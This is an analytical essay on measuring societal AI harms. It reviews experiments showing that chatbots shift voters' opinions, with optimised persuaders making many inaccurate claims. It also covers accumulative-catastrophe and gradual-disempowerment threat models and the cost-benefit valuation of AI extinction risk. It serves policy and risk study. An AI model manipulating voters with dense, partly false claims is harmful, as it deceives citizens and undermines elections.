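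Ben Nimmo, an investigator of online propaganda who later joined OpenAI, proposed the Breakout Scale in 2020. It sorts influence operations into six categories by how far they spread, from messages that stay within one community on one platform to those that lead to a policy response or a call for violence. OpenAI has used the scale in its reports on misuse. The scale can rate an operation without counting deaths or financial losses, but Nimmo designed it for public posts. A campaign conducted in private chats could change 25,000 votes and remain near the bottom of the scale because its messages didn't spread beyond those chats.

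Assessors can also compare the number of votes changed with the margin of victory. Judges in many countries do something similar when they ask whether irregularities could have altered a result. The comparison captures what the citizens lost, but only after the votes are counted. A campaign that changed the result of a close election would not have changed the result of a landslide, so a developer can't use the margin to decide whether to release a model. Before release, the best available measure is how far a conversation with the model moves people's opinions.

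### What the experiments found

Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots during real election campaigns and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. About two months before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to talk with a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated the candidates before and after the conversation. According to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The larger effect was about four times that of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

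The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 elections. The chatbots moved opposing voters in those countries by about 10 points. American voters may have had firmer opinions about two very familiar candidates.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* on the same day, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. The study involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The most persuasive unmodified model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved opinion by nearly 12 points. The researchers estimated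 that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

The best instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which made models 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling them to be as persuasive as possible. But the fully optimised chatbots made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30 per cent of those were inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more convincing. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point.

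One 2025 result is a problem for OpenAI's preference for monitoring. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of a dozen possible replies. This raised a small open model's effect on people's views from about 6 points to about 9, level with an earlier version of GPT-4o. Anyone can download such a model, and its maker can't see how they use it. It is also far too small to fall under the American laws on frontier models.

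In the two American studies in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The British experiments support the finding on tailoring but not the one on interaction. In them, a conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model, and the sample was large enough to make that difference hard to dismiss.

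Some of the same researchers later compared AI with skilled humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The humans included champion debaters, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When the researchers restricted the AI to messages of human length, written at human speed, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. An ordinary campaign can't get the same result by training its staff, because the advantage comes from how much a machine can write in a few seconds.

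Participants in these experiments were poor at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with a participant's feeling that the other side had lied. A system that relies on complaints from deceived voters would therefore miss most of the deception.

### The sample campaign, worked through

The sample campaign switches 25,000 of 5 million voters, or half of one per cent. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, estimate that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, so the campaign's average effect is within that range. Surveys before and after the campaign would probably not detect a change this small, even though it turns a defeat by 30,000 votes into a victory by 20,000.

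The number of conversations needed depends on how often they change a vote. If one opposing voter in ten switches, roughly the size of the Canadian and Polish effects on voting intentions, the campaign needs conversations with 250,000 people, about a tenth of the other side's supporters. If one in 40 switches, it needs to reach a million, or two-fifths of them.

Timing also matters, because opinions drift back. In the 2025 British experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect remained after a month. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months and found that the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or about 14 per cent of its original size. The table assumes that the campaign initially persuades 25,000 people to switch their votes and that this effect fades at the same rate as the effect on opinions.

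| When the conversations take place | Voters still switched on election day | Result for the campaign's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| The day before | 25,000 | Wins by 20,000 |
| One month before | 9,000 to 10,500 | Loses by 9,000 to 12,000 |
| Five to ten months before | 3,500 | Loses by 23,000 |

The campaign needs just over 15,000 switched voters on election day, so it would fail if it stopped a month early. To still have 25,000 switched voters after a month, it would have to switch between 60,000 and 70,000 at the start. Under a threshold based on immediate persuasion, all three campaigns would count as equally dangerous, although only one changes the government.

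### Outside the laboratory

These experiments measured how participants said they felt about a candidate or a policy, not how they voted in an actual election. Moving someone from 20 to 24 on a scale of support usually doesn't change their vote. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. The 10-point effects elsewhere are more worrying for close contests with many undecided voters.

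A real campaign would probably struggle most with getting people to talk to its chatbot. Researchers paid their participants, who read and answered messages for up to 15 minutes. Most voters do not want to spend that long arguing about housing policy with a campaign's chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that messages vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are. An advertisement that 3 million people see could easily matter more than a much more persuasive chatbot that 20,000 people use.

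Voters also hear from the other side. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), but no rival chatbot argued against it. If both parties use equally good systems, much of the effect may cancel out. Distrust could also make AI less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased.

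But the experiments may also understate the danger. They mostly tested a single conversation with an unfamiliar system, whereas hundreds of millions of people consult the same chatbot every week and many trust it. A slight political bias in its answers would already have a large audience, and repetition might offset the fading of its effect. Settling this would require an experiment that follows people through months of ordinary use, which nobody has yet run. The company that supplies the chatbot would be in the best position both to manipulate voters this way and to detect such manipulation.

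### Damage that builds up

A society can usually recover from one bad election by holding another. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes how it could gradually lose that ability. She distinguishes decisive from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, typically caused by an AI system far more capable than humans, that kills everyone or permanently ends human control. An accumulative catastrophe begins with smaller harms that AI is already causing or could soon cause. These harms weaken a society until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

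In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights make one another worse. People who no longer trust any source of news can't agree on how to respond to a cyberattack, and an economy already in trouble can't pay for repairs. These interactions matter more than the sum of the harms, so an assessor who examined each harm separately could correctly place every one below the threshold for severe harm and still miss the danger.

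The sample campaign could be one step in such a process. If the government it brings to power replaces the judges who handle election complaints, the next campaign faces less risk of punishment and so needs to change fewer minds. By the third election, the opposition may be losing contests that no chatbot influenced. An assessment of the first campaign would correctly record one changed result but greatly understate the harm.

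Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that humanity could lose control without any collapse and without any AI system trying to seize power. In their account, institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but also because institutions have depended on people. Companies need workers and customers. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and a ruler who ignores all of them soon runs into trouble.

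AI could remove this dependence one job at a time. Each company that replaces staff with cheaper software is acting sensibly, and competitors who refuse may go out of business. Governments would then collect more of their revenue from the owners of AI and less from wages, so they would have less reason to listen to citizens, as has often happened in states funded by oil. The owners could spend some of their wealth on lobbying and on the AI systems that produce much of the news and entertainment. Citizens could still vote, but their votes would decide less, and their preferences might come to follow what the systems around them encouraged.

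Kulveit and colleagues regard the outcome of this process as an existential catastrophe if people can't reverse it, even if most people are still alive. The harmed unit is then all of humanity rather than one society, though there may still be no deaths. A framework limited to deaths and financial losses would therefore miss both the stolen election and one way humanity could permanently lose its future.

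### Three disputes over harm to society

Neither theory has a clear threshold. Almost any social problem could be a step towards an accumulative catastrophe, so two assessors could draw opposite conclusions from the same fall in trust in newspapers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking indicators such as the share of income that goes to human labour and the share of important decisions that AI makes. But nobody knows which value would mean that people had lost control, and a high share of AI decisions is less alarming if people can reverse them at any time. Reversibility would be a better test. An assessor can check whether voters can still remove a government and whether it obeys court rulings against it. These checks still require judgement, as did setting the British figure of 50 deaths.

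Sceptics also point out that societies adapt, as democracies did after radio propaganda and television advertising caused alarm. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found just 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral around the 2024 elections in Britain, France and the EU, and no sign that any of them changed a result. Google relies partly on such "social defenses" when it recommends only moderate security for manipulative models. The record so far supports this confidence about fake videos, but it offers little evidence about chatbots that can out-argue a champion debater. Kulveit and colleagues think that past societies adapted because their rulers and employers still needed ordinary people. If they are right and AI ends that need, past recoveries are poor evidence that societies will adapt again.

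The free speech objection is the most serious, because governments have already acted in ways that justify it. A 2019 Singapore law lets ministers order corrections to false statements when doing so is in the public interest. That includes preventing a loss of public confidence in the government, which any effective critic causes. In October 2024, a US federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because it probably violated the right to free speech.

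Romania went further in December 2024, when its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election that Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider, had won with 23 per cent of the vote. The judges relied on intelligence reports about a covert TikTok campaign, and cited undeclared funding and the hidden use of digital technology and AI. They didn't establish how many votes the campaign had changed, and probably nobody could have. The following month the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, warned that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone. Georgescu's voters could reasonably feel that the court had taken their election away, rather than the TikTok campaign.

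Rules about conduct are safer than rules about content because they don't require officials to decide which political claims are true. A law can require campaigns to disclose who pays for a chatbot, and ban fake accounts that pose as neighbours. Such a law would cover the sample campaign if it hid its sponsor, but not an open campaign that misled voters with true but selective facts. A free country probably has to accept that limit. After the sample campaign, though, a government led by the candidate who benefited would be responsible for enforcing even this narrow law.

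## Extinction risk weighed for people alive today

Governments routinely put a dollar value on changes in people's risk of death, which they struggle to do for harms such as a stolen election. Economists can value extinction risk the same way, counting only people alive today. This method can justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on prevention, but it can also justify accepting a very high risk of extinction if the AI that creates the risk might greatly lengthen people's lives.

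### The price of a small risk

US agencies will spend about $13 million to prevent one expected death, an amount economists call the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,300 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. US agencies estimate this willingness to pay mainly from the extra wages workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies more often ask people directly.

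Removing the sample extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 for one year would therefore be worth $1,300 to each American, or about $440 billion to all 340 million. The method works best for small risks, because at the same rate, removing a 1 in 10 chance of death would be worth $1.3 million to each person, which few people could pay.

The $440 billion covers only about 34,000 of the 800,000 expected deaths a year. Under Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on analysing regulations, US agencies focus on costs and benefits to American citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. A 2023 revision explained when agencies could consider global effects, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. President Trump ordered the White House budget office to revoke that revision, and the office reinstated the 2003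 version in February 2025.

At $13 million each, 800,000 deaths worldwide come to $10.4 trillion. But the value assigned to each death depends on what people can pay, so an assessor who used each country's own figure would value a death in Malawi at a small fraction of a death in Ohio. Using one figure for everybody avoids this, but the total is then no longer what the people at risk would pay.

### What a later death is worth

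A discount rate reduces the value of a cost or benefit for every year until it occurs. The 2003 circular sets rates of 3 and 7 per cent. The 2023 revision replaced them with 2 per cent, falling gradually to 1.1 per cent for effects in the distant future, according to the National Law Review. The budget office also restored the 1992 version of its separate guidance for federal spending programmes (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

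HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), part of the British government's Green Book guidance, sets a standard discount rate of 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent for years 31 to 75, and 2.5 per cent for years 76 to 125. Two percentage points of the initial 3.5 reflect the expectation that people will be richer and so gain less from an extra pound. Half a point reflects impatience, and one point allows for unpredictable catastrophes. The rate for health and lives is lower, starting at 1.5 per cent, because an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable as incomes rise.

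| Annual rate | Where it applies | Weight of a death prevented in 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | US, higher rate | 51% | 3% |
| 3% | US, lower rate | 74% | 23% |
| 2% | US, 2023 revision (revoked) | 82% | 37% |
| 1.5%, then 1.3% after 30 years | UK, health and lives | 86% | 50% |

Agencies may also raise the value of a statistical life as incomes grow, which offsets some of the discounting. The choice of discount rate changes the result by less than a factor of two for a danger in the next decade, but by a factor of about fifteen over 50 years.

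The British allowance for catastrophes works poorly for measures that prevent them. It lowers the value of future benefits partly because a disaster might intervene, even when the benefit is avoiding that disaster. In June 2026, an independent review for HM Treasury, *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), instead recommended discount rates of 3 per cent for ordinary projects, including health, and 1.5 per cent for projects like pandemic preparedness, which are most valuable when society is in deep trouble.

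### $400 billion to protect Americans

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply the American method to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They take their risk estimates mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of disaster over the next century at 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. An American's chance of dying in such an event in the next ten years is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

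Shulman and Thornley consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit to Americans in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's people, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
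2. Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those deaths are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7 per cent for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.

The package therefore passes comfortably, even if only Americans who are already alive count, because they receive about 80 per cent of the benefit, or $517 billion. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the department's central value of $11.8 million, a 3 per cent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

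The weakest input is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000. This estimate is plausible but not measured. The package would fail the cost-benefit test if it reduced risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points on the cautious figures, or about 0.025 on the central ones.

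Most of the roughly $320 billion that Shulman and Thornley itemise would go to defences against pandemics, and at most $10 billion to AI safety and governance. The AI part is easy to justify because it is small. Even on the cautious figures, $10 billion would be well spent if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

Counting only Americans leaves out more than 96 per cent of the 5 million expected deaths that the package would prevent. This matters most for expensive measures. If the same reduction in risk cost $1 trillion, it would fail the cautious test for the US alone but be worth buying for a group of countries that shared the bill.

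Shulman and Thornley also count what living people would pay for the sake of others. If each American would give $5 a year to help humanity recover from a disaster, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where a few survivors could start again, even though such refuges would save hardly anyone alive today. Future generations count in this calculation only as much as present citizens care about them, which makes the policy easier to defend in a democracy.

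### Jones and the share of national income

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks what share of a country's income would be worth spending on AI's existential risk alone. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in lost activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head ($85,000).

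In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety until the last dollar does as much good in one use as in the other. The best share to spend on safety, s, then satisfies this formula:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. Jones first tries low values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for risk and 180 years for the value of life. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so s is a little under 2 per cent of income.

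For the full calculation, Jones assumes a 1 per cent chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a decade. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. When Jones varied the inputs in 10 million simulations, the best share averaged 8.1 per cent. It was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in a third. Adding one future generation as large as the present one raises the baseline result from 15.8 to 29.5 per cent.

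These shares look too high, at least in the draft of March 2025. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values an average American's remaining life a decade from now at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only about 0.4 years' income. The model seems to include ten years of safety spending but only one year of the consumption that people give up for it. If the cost covers all ten years and the other baseline inputs stay the same, even the first dollar is worth spending only when the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question, so anyone who accepts those estimates could still justify a large budget.

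The sample extinction risk adds up to about 0.1 per cent over a decade. At that level, Jones's baseline formula gives a budget of zero, whereas Shulman and Thornley would pay $400 billion for a reduction of the same size. They disagree about how much spending reduces the risk. The $400 billion is about 1.4 per cent of a year's American GDP, and in Jones's baseline that share of income lowers the risk by only 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume. Part of the gap may reflect a real difference, since defences against pandemics are better understood than defences against AI, but nobody has measured either figure.

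### Bostrom's 97 per cent

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also counts only people alive today. He takes a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone, and asks when these people would gain from the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

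In his simplest model, the world either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, roughly the difference between global life expectancy (73) and the median age (a little over 30). If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 per cent, the level for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. People would then live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when:

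(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x must be below about 97 per cent, a limit far above the sample extinction risk. At that limit, each person gives up 40 expected years of life for a 3 per cent chance of living another 1,400 years and a 97 per cent chance of dying immediately.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on the promised lifespan. If success added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the limit would rise to 67 per cent.

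### Waiting for a safer launch

The system can also be launched after a delay, which gives researchers time to make it safer. But about 1 in 40 people die each year in Bostrom's model, and they lose their chance of a longer life. Waiting is worthwhile as long as a year's progress on safety saves more expected years of life than that year's deaths take away. The table applies Bostrom's formula to several starting risks and rates of progress.

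| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly reductions in risk are relative, so at 10 per cent a year a risk of 50 per cent falls to 45 per cent after the first year. A long wait is unnecessary when progress is very fast and often pointless when it is very slow. The waits look moderate, but the risk at launch can still be very high. At 10 per cent a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone has fallen to about 19 per cent.

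Discounting has a much larger effect on the simple model. At 3 per cent a year, an expected 1,400 years of life is worth about 33 years today, and an expected 40 years is worth about 18. The benefit of success shrinks far more than the loss from failure, so the highest acceptable risk drops from 97 to 44 per cent.

| Yearly discount rate | Highest acceptable risk, now or never |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
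| 0.5% (British allowance for impatience) | 81% |
| 1.5% (initial British rate for lives) | 61% |
| 3% (lower US rate) | 44% |
| 7% (higher US rate) | 26% |

Bostrom intends his discount rate to cover only impatience, whereas official rates also cover other things, so the comparison with government practice is rough. Still, a government that discounted these lives as it discounts other benefits would accept far less risk than the headline figure. Discounting also lengthens the waits. With a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 10 per cent a year, a 3 per cent rate extends the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Discounting can instead shorten the wait if life after the launch would be much better than life now, because impatient people would want the improvement sooner.

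Bostrom also adjusts his model for people who value extra years less the more they already have. He notes that few of us would accept a coin toss between doubling our remaining life and dying immediately. The adjustment makes his model more cautious, but not dramatically.

He also separates the time needed to build such a system from any pause before its release. Once the system exists, researchers can test it directly, so he expects safety to improve fastest in the first months. The best plan is often to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A medical breakthrough that slowed ageing without superintelligence would justify a longer pause, since fewer people would die during the wait.

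The average of 40 years hides differences between age groups. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the formula without discounting gives an immediate launch as best for someone with 8 years left to live, and a wait of nearly 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier date than those who are comfortable. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would also bring the best date forward.

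### Why the same people get different advice

Shulman and Thornley, and separately Jones, ask how much it is worth paying to reduce a risk, but they leave out most of AI's possible benefits to the people exposed to it. Bostrom includes a possible gain of 1,360 years of life for each of those people. With a benefit that large, even a very dangerous launch can raise their life expectancy.

Jones reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when he asked how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. He found that relatively large risks could be worth taking if AI also lowered mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), which extends that work, shows that the case for accepting such risks weakens if the economy would also grow without advanced AI. Bostrom's case weakens too, because people stand to lose more from a launch when their prospects without one are better.

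Bostrom's assumptions strengthen the case for spending on safety. A one-percentage-point rise in the risk of immediate death reduces life expectancy by 0.4 years for people who have 40 years left, but by 14 years if a successful launch would give them 1,400. A reader could therefore accept both Bostrom's argument and a safety budget far larger than Shulman and Thornley's. Their advice conflicts when safety requires a delay that money can't shorten, because a long delay protects people from a failed launch but some of them die of old age in the meantime.

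### Objections and replies

The 1,400 years is an assumption, and nobody has shown that superintelligence could stop ageing. But the highest acceptable risk stays high even if such lifespans are unlikely. If a successful launch had a 1 in 10 chance of producing them and otherwise changed nothing, the average would be 176 years and the highest acceptable risk 77 per cent. With a 1 in 100 chance, the highest acceptable risk would be 25 per cent. Because a small chance of an enormous benefit has so much effect on the result, there is good reason to distrust the result when that chance is a guess. The simple formula also leaves out outcomes worse than death. Critics worry, for example, that whoever controlled such a system could keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

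The formula gives the same result for a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies as for the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that the risk can stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. Each person's prospects beforehand are the same in both cases, as they were with the sample extinction risk and 800,000 scattered deaths a year. But certain death for 97 per cent would leave about 240 million people to carry on, while the gamble would probably leave nobody, and that difference matters to anyone who cares about humanity's survival.

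Most people care about what happens after they die. In a survey that Shulman and Thornley cite, 23 per cent of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that nearly wiped out humanity. The figure rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted respondents to consider long-term consequences. Critics argue that Bostrom's calculation omits these concerns even though existing people hold them.

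Bostrom replies that concern for relatives can favor either a later or an earlier launch, since grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and younger people may want to hurry to save their parents. This is a fair answer about family, but it doesn't address the wish for humanity to continue, which he leaves to an analysis that also counts future people.

That wish would have to be very strong to reverse his result. Suppose never launching would guarantee humanity's survival. A person would have to value that survival as much as about 12,200 extra years of their own life to bring the highest acceptable risk down to 10 per cent. With a 3 per cent discount rate, they would have to value it about six times as much as the rest of their own life. Some people who would die for their children might say they value it that much, but a gift of $5 a year suggests a much weaker commitment.

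Bostrom has told critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one possible component of a more complicated ethical position and thinks it is worth examining separately. His earlier work explored the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people. He adds that governments mostly act for their current citizens, so their usual basis for decisions is even narrower than the person-affecting view. In the paper, he supports no particular policy and warns that a badly designed pause could push development into secret or military programmes.

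These replies justify publishing the analysis, but they don't justify quoting 97 per cent as a risk society should accept. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient with heart disease can refuse an operation, but if one company launched a superintelligence, all 8 billion people would be exposed to the risk, including those who would rather have waited. HSE's individual limit is meant for risks like this, which other people impose.

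## Extinction risk weighed for future generations

If only people alive today count, a war that kills 99 per cent of them is almost as bad as one that kills everyone. Derek Parfit thought this conclusion was a serious mistake. Those who agree with him also count the people who would live later if humanity survived. On some estimates, there would be so many of these people that preventing extinction is a better use of money than almost anything else. Some critics deny that people who are never born lose anything. Others accept that future lives count but dispute the arithmetic.

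### Parfit's three outcomes

Near the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent. Almost everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before, but Parfit asks how much worse. With today's population, the smaller war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the larger war would kill only 80 million more. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the smaller war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much bigger.

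Parfit's reason was that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth could remain habitable for another billion years. The survivors of the smaller war could eventually rebuild, but nobody would come after the larger one. He thought people who care about the total happiness of everyone who ever lives might agree with him, as might people who care about the sciences, the arts and moral progress.

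### Bostrom's numbers

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how much happiness is at stake. If 10 billion people could live around each of the roughly 10^13 stars in our galaxy's supercluster, the region could support 10^23 people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that safety matters far more than developing technology quickly. Because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of a few decades loses a tiny fraction of what is possible, while extinction loses all of it. He calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

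Bostrom also points out that this conclusion depends on who counts. For a utilitarian concerned only with people who exist or will exist anyway, extinction in 2003 would have meant the loss of about 40 years of life for each of some six billion people. He considered this enormous loss comparable to world poverty or disease. Such a utilitarian would also have to weigh safety against speed, the trade-off behind Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence.

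In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom calculated that, even without space travel, there will be 10^16 future lives if a billion people at a time live on Earth for a billion years, each for about a century. That is more than a million lives for every person alive today. Almost all of them would count for almost nothing at the discount rates that governments apply to later benefits, so the argument also needs the premise that a life counts equally whenever it is lived. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom recommended maximising the probability of an "OK outcome" for humanity, though only as a rule of thumb.

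### Strong longtermism

*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) turned this reasoning into a general claim about priorities. Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their impact on the far future, which begins roughly a century from now. It holds that in the most important decisions, such as how a society spends its money, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. The claim is comparative, so it doesn't imply that helping people now does little good.

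Greaves and MacAskill use insecticide-treated bednets as their standard for near-term good. Bednets save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They then estimate what $100 spent on reducing extinction risk would achieve, using three figures for the number of future lives. The lowest, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. They consider 10^24 the lowest reasonable expectation, because even a small chance of settling other planets accounts for most of the average.

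| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10^14 are to come | If 10^18 | If 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Preventing an AI catastrophe | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

Asteroid detection has the best evidence, since astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but it does worse than bednets on the lowest estimate. Work on AI does better than bednets on every estimate but has the weakest evidence. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe in the next century, and that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard data support estimates of this kind.

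A government may be able to justify the spending without counting future lives. On the same AI assumptions, $1 billion would save an expected 80,000 lives among the 8 billion people alive now, or one for every $12,500. That is about three times the cost of saving a life with bednets, but roughly a thousandth of what US agencies will spend to prevent a death. Counting future people changes the conclusion mainly when AI safety is compared with the most effective charities.

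### The sample extinction risk again

The sample catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone. Suppose a safety programme cuts that chance by a tenth, or 1 in 100,000, for one year. The table compares that reduction with preventing the 60 deaths the sample chatbot causes in a year.

| Who counts | Expected lives saved | Compared with the chatbot's 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 80,000 | About 1,300 times as many |
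| 10^14 future lives | 1 billion | About 17 million times as many |
| 10^16 future lives | 100 billion | About 1.7 billion times as many |

If the safety programme and ending the chatbot deaths cost about the same, the safety programme takes priority whether or not future people count, but counting them changes how much it must be shown to achieve. If only present people count, it must lower the chance of extinction by about 1 in 130 million to match ending the chatbot deaths. If 10^16 future lives also count, a reduction of 6 in a quadrillion is enough. No one could measure an effect that small, so a company that neglected its chatbot could always claim that its safety research achieved more, and a regulator couldn't disprove it.

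That makes the number of future lives a poor basis for a regulatory threshold, though it doesn't show that those lives are worth less. Greaves and MacAskill take seriously the related worry that their argument may depend on letting tiny probabilities of enormous benefits decide what is best. They say they may be unable to do without that assumption, though they think they could relax most of their others.

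### Future people, or humanity itself

Extinction would prevent all future lives and also end humanity. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2020) separates these two losses. One reason to prevent extinction is that we should maximise the number of happy lives. Another is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that trying to sustain it is the right response to this value. Someone who values a cathedral in this way will protect it without wanting as many cathedrals as possible.

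In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen explains why the deaths alone may not account for the horror of extinction. Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and too soon. The main difference is that other people will outlive them.

The two units lead to different verdicts when humanity survives in smaller numbers. Suppose families freely choose to have fewer children, and over several centuries the population settles at 1 billion instead of 8 billion. If each life lasts a century, 70 trillion fewer people would live over the next million years. Anyone who wants to maximise the number of happy lives should regard this as far worse than a world war, but someone who values humanity itself may see little wrong with it.

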